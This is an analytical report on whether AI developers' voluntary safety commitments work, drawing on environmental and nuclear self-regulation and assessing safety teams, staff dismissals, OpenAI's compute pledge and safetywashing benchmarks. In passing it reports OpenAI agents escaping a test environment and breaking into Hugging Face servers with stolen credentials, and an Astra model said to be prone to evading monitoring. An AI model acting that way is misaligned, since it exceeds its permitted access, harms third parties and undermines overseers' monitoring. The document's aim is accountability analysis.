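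Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out when this strategy is worthwhile. Their central assumption is that citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed. Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth $100 million to the people living near a group of factories, and campaigning for it would cost them $40 million. They would gain $60 million overall, so they campaign. Now suppose the factories voluntarily make pollution cuts worth $65 million to the residents. A law would then add only $35 million, less than the campaign would cost, so the residents don't campaign.

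Everyone gains in this example, because the residents get $65 million instead of $60 million and the factories escape the stricter law. Self-regulation that prevents a law can therefore benefit the public, and Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which it does. They also found that companies released less toxic pollution where membership of conservation groups had grown, which they took as a measure of the threat of regulation. But people who join conservation groups may also pressure local companies directly, as neighbours and customers, so the threat of a law may not fully explain the difference.

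The good result depends on the factories having already made the cuts. If the factories only promise cuts, the residents may give up their campaign and get nothing. AI developers' commitments are mostly promises about future conduct, and a company can revise its policy after the legislature has moved on to other issues.

Weak promises can be enough to hold off regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on American environmental policy in which voters, activists and government officials learned about companies' voluntary programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. People's answers in an experiment may not match how they vote or campaign. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful about joint declarations such as those in Washington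 and Seoul, because a long list of signatories makes a declaration more effective at holding off regulation, whether or not it improves safety.

Governments can also undermine self-regulation. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* compares agreements between industry and regulators in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France. Companies carried out these agreements when regulators could credibly commit to them, which was harder where power was divided among many bodies. Comparing a few countries cannot isolate one cause, but the reasoning applies readily to AI in the United States. A company has less reason to keep an expensive promise to the White House if Congress or a state may regulate it anyway.

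### ISO 14001 and outside auditors

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes a management system but sets no limits on pollution. An outside auditor must assess a facility before it can call itself certified, which the early Responsible Care did not require.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 facilities covered by the US Clean Air Act and found that those certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In a separate analysis of about 3,700 American facilities, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, they found that joining ISO 14001 also improved compliance with government regulations. They argue that certification works like membership in a club with a good reputation. A facility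 gets more credit from customers and regulators for joining than for doing the same work alone, and the audit discourages it from taking the credit without doing the work.

Potoski and Prakash call ISO 14001 a "weak sword" because its monitoring and penalties are mild. If even mild checks help, that is encouraging for AI. But managers decide whether to seek certification, and those who do may already have been planning to cut pollution. Statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this.

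Other studies have not found the same benefit. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance, including one by King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak. Nemati and colleagues also point out that a heavy polluter may seek certification to reduce public pressure and government inspections. ISO 14001's outside checks probably helped a little in some cases. Much may depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, as a later experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, showed.

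### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

The strongest case for self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams are hard to fool because they include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like.

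In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, Rees describes safety at US nuclear plants before Three Mile Island as appalling, and he credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with a large part in transforming it. The title refers to the companies' shared risk that a serious accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them.

King and Lenox point to three advantages INPO had over Responsible Care. It involved fewer companies, they competed less because the government regulated their business, and a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backed the scheme. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored INPO's advice therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment in front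 of his peers.

Rees's evidence is also limited. He studied one industry, with no similar nuclear plants outside INPO for comparison, and the government changed its own rules after Three Mile Island. Severe accidents are so rare that the industry could have gone a long time without one even if INPO had achieved little.

In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), POGO, a group that monitors the US government, accused the NRC of giving way to the industry. It quoted an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If POGO was right, fear of the NRC explains less of INPO's record than King and Lenox suppose. But a regulator can influence companies without intervening often, provided they believe it will act when INPO calls on it, so the 1987 complaint is compatible with the shutdown order.

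### When inspectors make a promise more believable

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the legal conditions directly in a 2010 paper in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. They followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to finding and reporting their own violations, and they asked which of these facilities later complied better with the law.

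Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. Because regulators choose whom to inspect and companies choose whether to make a commitment, these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Short and Toffel measured compliance with the law, which is related to harm but not the same.

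Related research found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if inspectors had recently visited or the government had prosecuted them. A threat can thus lead a company to make a promise or admit a violation without much effort afterwards. An AI company's commitment therefore deserves less credit if it was made in the week of a vote on regulation than if it was made when nobody was demanding it. The company's record of keeping earlier promises should also count for a good deal.

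### Applying the conditions to AI developers

These studies give reason to assume, without other evidence, that an AI commitment has little or no effect on a company's conduct if outsiders cannot check it and breaking it carries no penalty. Signing one should hardly change anyone's opinion of the company. An outside audit or a regulator that can act on bad results would be a reason to expect a larger effect, though the mixed results for ISO 14001 suggest that an audit alone may not add much.

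King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Outsiders could get information unusually easily in the case they studied, because American factories had to report the same chemicals to the same register every year. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable register exists for the dangers of AI models. AI developers choose many of their own tests and replace them as models improve, so even an honest series of results may not show whether a company is becoming more careful.

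The lesson that self-regulation needs outside penalties applies well to AI. A trade association of AI developers would have the same trouble disciplining its members as the chemical association had, because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. Its board would also consist of the people it was supposed to discipline. Journalists and campaign groups can provide some outside penalty by publicising bad conduct, if they can find out about it.

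Self-regulation should be easier with only a few frontier developers, because each can watch the others and more easily spot one that shirks. But AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, so one that shares a safety technique may strengthen a competitor. Nuclear operators mostly served separate areas at government-controlled prices, so a company lost little by helping a neighbour run its reactor safely.

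Only some failures by one AI developer would hurt the others. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them, which gives each a reason to care how the others behave. But a smaller failure may just send customers to a competitor. The chemical companies also shared a reputation, and that was not enough to make Responsible Care work. King and Lenox suggest this was because the companies were protecting the industry's image, which a trade association can improve without reducing any pollution.

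The speed of AI development makes it harder to learn from experience. King and Lenox published their results eleven years after Responsible Care began, and they still could not rule out several other explanations. Such a slow study of an AI commitment would be of little use, because by then the company would have replaced its model many times and might have rewritten the commitment. INPO's inspectors could compare a plant's routines with those of the best plants without waiting for that kind of study, but reactors change slowly. AI developers have had much less time to discover which routines work, and a routine that suited last year's models may be inadequate for this year's.

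Rare harms are the hardest part of the comparison. Because accidents were scarce, King and Lenox measured routine emissions instead. Nuclear inspectors can also look at smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a misread gauge, because engineers understand how these can lead to a meltdown. An AI developer can count the times its safeguards failed or its model failed to follow an instruction, but nobody yet knows how well such counts predict a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. The chemical and nuclear industries also wrote their rules after learning from Bhopal and Three Mile Island what could go wrong, whereas AI developers are trying to write theirs before the worst accidents occur.

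## Judging a safety team

Even a careless company can afford a safety team, so outsiders learn more from the team's position and authority in the company than from its existence. Six checks help them assess the team.

| What to check | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Share of research staff | Yearly headcounts for safety and for all research, with descriptions of the jobs |
| Reporting line | Who sets the safety head's pay, and whether that person must also meet release dates |
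| Power to delay or stop a release | Written authority, and dated examples of releases that the team changed or stopped |
| Access to models and computing power | When the team received each model, and how much of the computing power it requested it got |
| Survival through reorganisations | Who did each task before and after, and with what budget |
| Freedom to disagree and to speak to outsiders | Contract terms, and what happened to people who objected |

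Much of what outsiders know on these points comes from leaked memos, press reports and people who have left.

### Why headcount is the weakest check

"Safety" has no fixed meaning as a job description. One employee may test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen while another keeps a chatbot from swearing at customers, and a company can count both as safety staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom study severe dangers. If it also counts another 100 of them who make its products more reliable, the share of its researchers counted as safety staff rises from 5% to 15%, though nobody's work has changed.

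A safety team can also lose influence without losing staff. In 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind, its AI research laboratory, to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the move would compromise the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats.

Large changes in headcount are more informative. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). A company would struggle to attribute a fall that steep to relabeled jobs.

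Headcount also matters when it is close to zero. If reviewers are right that xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, has no meaningful safety team, the other five checks hardly apply, because there is nobody to test a model or object to its release. xAI could refute the charge fairly easily by naming the people responsible for safety and describing a release they changed.

### Who the team reports to

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader, as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI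 had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

The merger could help the safety staff, because people who work beside the researchers hear about a new model sooner and may be able to fix a problem during training, when changes are easier to make. But one executive is now responsible for both progress and caution, and could settle a conflict between them before the chief executive or the board learns that anyone disagreed.

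Google moved its team in the opposite direction, away from the researchers, and critics also feared for its independence. Departments with names like "global affairs" usually deal with governments and public policy, so a safety team inside one may come under pressure to protect the company's image. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024), saying that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could appropriately publish.

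Critics can find a loss of independence in either kind of move, so their complaints alone are weak evidence. A more useful test is whether the safety head can take a disagreement to the board without a superior's permission. Neither company's reorganisation shows whether this is possible.

### Spreading safety staff through other teams

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

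OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, a technology news site. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Constantin (2026) added this reply to *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article based on the original Financial Times report. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

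The two accounts differ less than the argument over the word "disbanded" suggests. OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken on separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team now had the whole picture, but on OpenAI's account, Jain does. Whether that is enough depends on how much staff, time and authority Jain has to combine the specialists' findings, which OpenAI's statement did not cover.

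Spreading safety staff through other teams can increase their influence. A biologist who sits with the people training a model can raise a concern before anyone has set a launch date, whereas a separate safety team may not see the model until the launch is being prepared. The danger is that nobody judges the total risk, because each specialist looks at only one part of it. If three specialists each accept a 2% chance of a serious failure in their own area, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is almost 6%, even though nobody has decided that this total is acceptable.

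A safety team divided by specialty could also easily miss dangers that involve more than one specialty. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. One expert might measure how well such agents can hack and another might check the test environment, without either asking what agents skilled at hacking would do if they got out. The break-in came before the reported change to Preparedness, so that change did not cause it.

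To find out which effect the change had, an outsider would need to compare launches before and after it. If the specialists gained influence, they should be receiving models earlier, and the company should be able to show what it changed after they raised a problem. It should also be able to name the person who approved the latest release as a whole. If the change left nobody responsible, problems that involve two specialties will go unresolved, and the company will publish separate findings on each danger without an overall judgement.

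It would also help to know who decides the specialists' pay and promotion. A product manager who controls both can make objecting risky for a specialist's career, even if the specialist officially reports to the head of safety.

### Power over releases and the means to use it

OpenAI shelved the launch of a model in its Astra series around the start of October because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). This is fairly good evidence that safety tests could still stop a release two months after the reported change to Preparedness. It is weaker evidence of the safety team's own power, because senior executives may have made the decision for other reasons, such as embarrassment over the Hugging Face break-in and questions from Congress.

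One of those questions was about an Astra model that OpenAI had already released. In a September list of questions to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) stated that the company had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring. The senator asked why OpenAI had deployed it anyway, weeks after its agents had hacked other firms. OpenAI may have had a good answer, such as extra safeguards that made up for the weaker monitoring. An outsider would want to know whether the safety team recommended the release and whether anyone overruled the team.

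A safety team that can veto a launch also needs enough time and computing power to find serious problems. If it receives a finished model three days before launch, it can do little more than write the safety report. Researchers also need computing power to run large models and test safeguards. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote after resigning in 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare. A company can therefore weaken a team by giving other projects priority for computing power, even if the team keeps its formal powers.

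### Whether the work survives a reorganisation

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team when the team's leaders left in 2024. In February 2026 it also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), an unsigned blog post. The dispute over Preparedness followed that summer. OpenAI has also changed its head of safety systems twice, from Lilian Weng to Heidecke in 2024 and then to Jain in 2026.

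This record is a reason to give little weight to an OpenAI team's name or its plans for the distant future, but it does not show that the safety work stopped. Fast-growing companies reorganise frequently, and OpenAI may have merged and renamed its product teams as often as its safety teams. If so, the changes to its safety teams are weaker evidence of neglect.

Following the tasks works better than following the teams. For example, an outsider could list the tests that Preparedness ran on one model, then check who ran them on the next model and whether any had been dropped. A company that has only moved people around should easily be able to match every old task to a new owner. If it can name the new team but not the person who now does the old team's hardest job, that job has probably lost priority.

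### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The hardest check is whether safety staff can disagree with the company and speak to outsiders without being punished. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

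OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

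The three published a four-page letter on 8 October disputing this. They denied having leaked concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra to The Information, a technology news site, and they denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. In separate posts, each gave a short explanation:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
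- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and had not acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

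Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company that fires people for mishandling secrets has a legitimate reason not to publish those secrets, but withholding the details would also protect a company that was retaliating. The different explanations that Korbak and Wang reported also fit both accounts, because OpenAI may have found several unrelated violations or looked for a pretext in each case.

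Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, took a sensible middle position. As quoted by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought the type of information OpenAI accused the three of mishandling mattered a great deal, and that the company had disclosed too little. OpenAI could probably describe the type without revealing the information itself.

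Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other staff from contacting outside evaluators. Employees who believe a misjudged message could get them fired will send fewer messages, including ones OpenAI would want them to send. The three said their former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. They were in contact with some of those colleagues, but they also had an interest in making the claim.

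An independent review would help settle the matter. The three fired researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The committee could examine the evidence in private and publish a conclusion about whether the punishment matched how OpenAI had handled similar cases outside the safety team. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or limiting its access. If METR has at least as much access a year later, that fear will look mistaken.

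### Contracts, hotlines and public disagreement

Outsiders can check contract terms more easily than motives. In 2024 OpenAI staff objected that the company had asked people to sign agreements not to criticise it and had tied these agreements to their shares. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for the change but warned that staff might still fear being fired and sued. While such agreements are in force, a lack of complaints from former staff is very little evidence that a company is acting responsibly.

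Hilton was one of the current and former AI company employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter that June, which VentureBeat published in full. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter to the company, the Office of Senator Schatz pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation. The office asked whether OpenAI followed such policies itself and whom its reporting channels reported to. The second question matters for any hotline, because employees have little reason to use one that reports to the executive they are complaining about.

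Employees who disagree openly and keep their jobs are better evidence that a company tolerates dissent than a policy is. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company of recklessness, two current employees publicly agreed with him. They evidently thought they could do so without serious consequences. If both are still there in a year and their careers have not suffered, Anthropic will have a decent claim to tolerate dissent, whether or not Coxon's accusation is right.

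### What a resignation is worth as evidence

Somebody who resigns in protest gives up a salary, possibly some shares, and the goodwill of a powerful employer, which is evidence that they are sincere. Commenters quoted by 爱范儿 argued that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. The request is fair because someone who is already rich gives up less by leaving, though their warning may still be correct.

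Outsiders hear mainly from the most alarmed employees, because those satisfied with their company's safety work rarely write essays about staying, and some who leave unhappy say nothing. To judge a safety team by its public resignations, an outsider also needs to know how common such alarm is on the team.

Counting public resignations can be badly misleading without knowing the size of the safety team. Suppose that 1% of the safety staff at each of two companies resign in protest every year. The company with 300 safety staff would have three resignations a year, and the one with 20 would have one every five years. The larger team would look more troubled although its members are no more alarmed, and a company with no safety staff would have no resignations to count.

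It is better to compare the departure rate of safety staff with that of other researchers at the same company. If 15% of the other researchers leave each year, 30 departures a year from a safety team of 200 would be normal, but 60 would need an explanation. Companies rarely publish these rates. OpenAI lost about half of its safety-focused staff within months in 2024, which was probably far above any normal rate, so it is much stronger evidence than the departures of a few well-known people. Even so, Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who had left. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman went to Anthropic, which suggests that they preferred its approach, but people also change employers for money or more interesting work.

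What a person could know matters as much as what they gave up. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people. But *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that he worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was well placed to see how hard the companies were racing, but less so to judge how Anthropic treated its safety team.

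Mrinank Sharma was better placed to judge, as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. Sharma resigned in February 2026, the same week as a researcher at OpenAI, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported both departures. Intelligibberish quotes Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", which is too general to count for much against Anthropic in particular. CBS News, in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), carried a video in October whose title referred to testimony by a later Anthropic whistleblower, but a title gives no basis for judging the company.

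David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is the most informative of the 2026 cases. He had worked there for three and a half years and led its safety team's transparency work. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, according to 爱范儿. In an October essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products and then fixing the problems it found. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable.

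Robinson praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, and blamed the company's rush from one launch to the next. That makes his account more believable than if he had criticized everything about the company. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

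Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply can both be true, since a company can improve its safeguards and still move too fast for them. Outsiders could check some of the disagreement if OpenAI published how many days its safety staff had with each of the 12 models before launch, what they asked for more time to test, and whether they got that time.

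## Judging safety spending and pledged computing power

Jan Leike's complaint that his team at OpenAI was short of computing power was more damaging because the company had promised a large supply less than a year earlier. Developers make such promises in dollars or in computing power, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Either figure can sound large while committing a company to very little.

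### Turning a headline sum into a yearly share

Suppose a developer announces that it will spend $100 million on AI safety over five years, or $20 million a year. If $12 million of that goes each year to projects the company was already running under another name, only $8 million a year is new. If the company's research budget is $8 billion a year, the new money raises safety's share of it by a tenth of a percentage point.

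Whether the company has already paid also matters, because a promise to spend money in five years depends on managers who may have left by then. A safety budget that an executive can reassign every quarter is a weaker commitment than money already in a university's account. Spending on work that pays for itself, such as filters that stop a chatbot from leaking customers' data, is weaker evidence of responsibility because a careless company would fund it too.

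### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Its task was to work out within four years how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the following four years.

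Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company. A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, according to six people familiar with its work.

OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Kahn's sources said that the team's regular budget was far below 20% and that senior managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one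 source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and lost his influence in the company. The sixth said the team had been short from the start. All six spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot weigh their motives. Still, they agreed there was a shortfall and the company did not dispute it at the time, which is fairly good evidence about what the team received.

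In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then wrote on social media that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced by NDTV). Neither the reported reply nor the post included a figure for the computing power that safety work had used so far.

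### How the wording made the pledge hard to check

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings, which the table applies to a hypothetical stock of chips that can do 100 units of work a year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
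| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing before closing it and could still keep its promise, because the fourth year runs until July 2027. So the reports of refused requests are good evidence that OpenAI gave the work low priority, but they do not prove that it broke the literal promise.

OpenAI was also vague about who would get the computing power. Altman's description of the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company" has some support in the original announcement, where OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI tied the 20% to the problem of controlling superintelligent systems, and described its work on making products such as ChatGPT safer as separate. Altman's wording could include that product work, which would make the pledge much easier to keep.

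The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to computing power that OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, but people soon left out this limit when describing the pledge. The Office of Senator Schatz asked about "20 percent of its computing resources", and Altman's post also omitted the date. The difference is large for a growing company. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of what it had in 2023 would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

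Outsiders could have checked OpenAI's pledge of computing power if the pledge had specified a number of chip-hours for each year and listed the research that counted towards it. OpenAI could then have published a yearly total for an auditor to confirm, but it does not appear to have published one.

Closing the team made the pledge even harder to track. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division rather than keep them "cloistered". The move may have helped the research, but it removed the one budget that people could easily compare with the promise.

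### Why it is hard to say what counts as safety

Customers will pay more for a model that follows instructions and rarely makes mistakes, and many safety researchers want the same things. Similarly, Superalignment planned to build an automated researcher, about as capable as a human one, to work on safety. A company could use the same system to make its models more powerful.

Monitoring how chips are used does not solve this problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which models the economics of how a developer divides its computing power, cites earlier work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from research into stronger models is harder, because the same experiment may serve both.

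The size of a safety commitment depends heavily on what its percentage is measured against, as OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 shows. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company expanded a system that monitors its models for unauthorised access, data theft and other dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The 2023 pledge used the same percentage but measured it against a different total. If the monitored work made up 30% of a company's computing, the monitoring would add 6% to the company's total.

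*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra cost. OpenAI is therefore paying for the monitoring itself, and the monitoring probably reduces risk. But a company whose agents have just broken into another firm has strong legal and commercial reasons to watch them more closely, whether or not it cares much about safety. The monitoring is also an operating cost, so adding it to a research budget would make the company's safety research look larger than it is.

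The same episode suggests that OpenAI could disclose more. In the week after it found that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it cut the chips allocated to Astra-class models by 59.2% and raised the allocation to other models by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If OpenAI can publish weekly changes by type of model, it could probably also publish an estimate of the chips allocated to safety research, provided it explained which projects it counted.

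### Safetywashing

A new model's higher scores on safety tests can also mislead an outsider who turns to results when spending is hard to count. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting work as safety research when it does not improve safety more than it improves a model's other abilities. They tested how easily common safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, allow this.

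The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

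| What a higher score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives replies that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resists one automated method of getting past its safeguards | TAP | −0.43 |
| Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
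| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. A company can raise its score on one of these just by training a larger model, then report the increase as progress on safety. If a model scores 9 points higher than its predecessor on a test of truthfulness, but its greater general capability would predict a rise of 8, only the remaining point is a reason to credit the company's safety work.

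The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of subject. Ren and colleagues studied calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Another measure, which isolates the error in confidence, correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

Some of these correlations may arise because developers with stronger models also do more safety training. But TruthfulQA scores also correlated with capability, at 0.70, among "base" models, which had not yet gone through the training that turns them into chatbots. The correlation is a reason to give the company less credit for safety work, though the improvement still has value because a more truthful model misleads fewer people, whatever made it truthful.

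Safetywashing can happen without deceit. Ren and colleagues attribute some of it to public relations, but they also describe researchers who label ordinary work as safety to win grants, and readers who assume that anything from a safety team must be safety research. An outsider can therefore ask a company to report, as Ren and colleagues recommend, how closely its chosen benchmarks track capability, without accusing anyone of lying.

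Later work has found more problems with the scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks for AI agents, using models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

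Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge. A weak model may do well on AgentHarm partly because it lacks the skill to finish the harmful task, and its developer deserves no credit for that.

Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, and developers have since released much stronger models. Safety scores can still be useful despite these results, since AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a separate test of whether models give harmful help. But a company that publishes only one score may have chosen a benchmark that favours its model, so a claim about a specific behaviour deserves more trust than a claim that a model is "safer".

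### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 for its first sale of shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so a safety spending figure there would be more credible than the same figure in a blog post.

Gan reports that, according to the filing, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. This share covers training new models and the company's internal use as well as safety research, so the amount spent on safety can't be worked out from it. The 73% would be the same whether safety research took 1% or 20% of the total. Gan uses 5% for safety in the calculations, but that is an assumption and not a figure from Anthropic's accounts.

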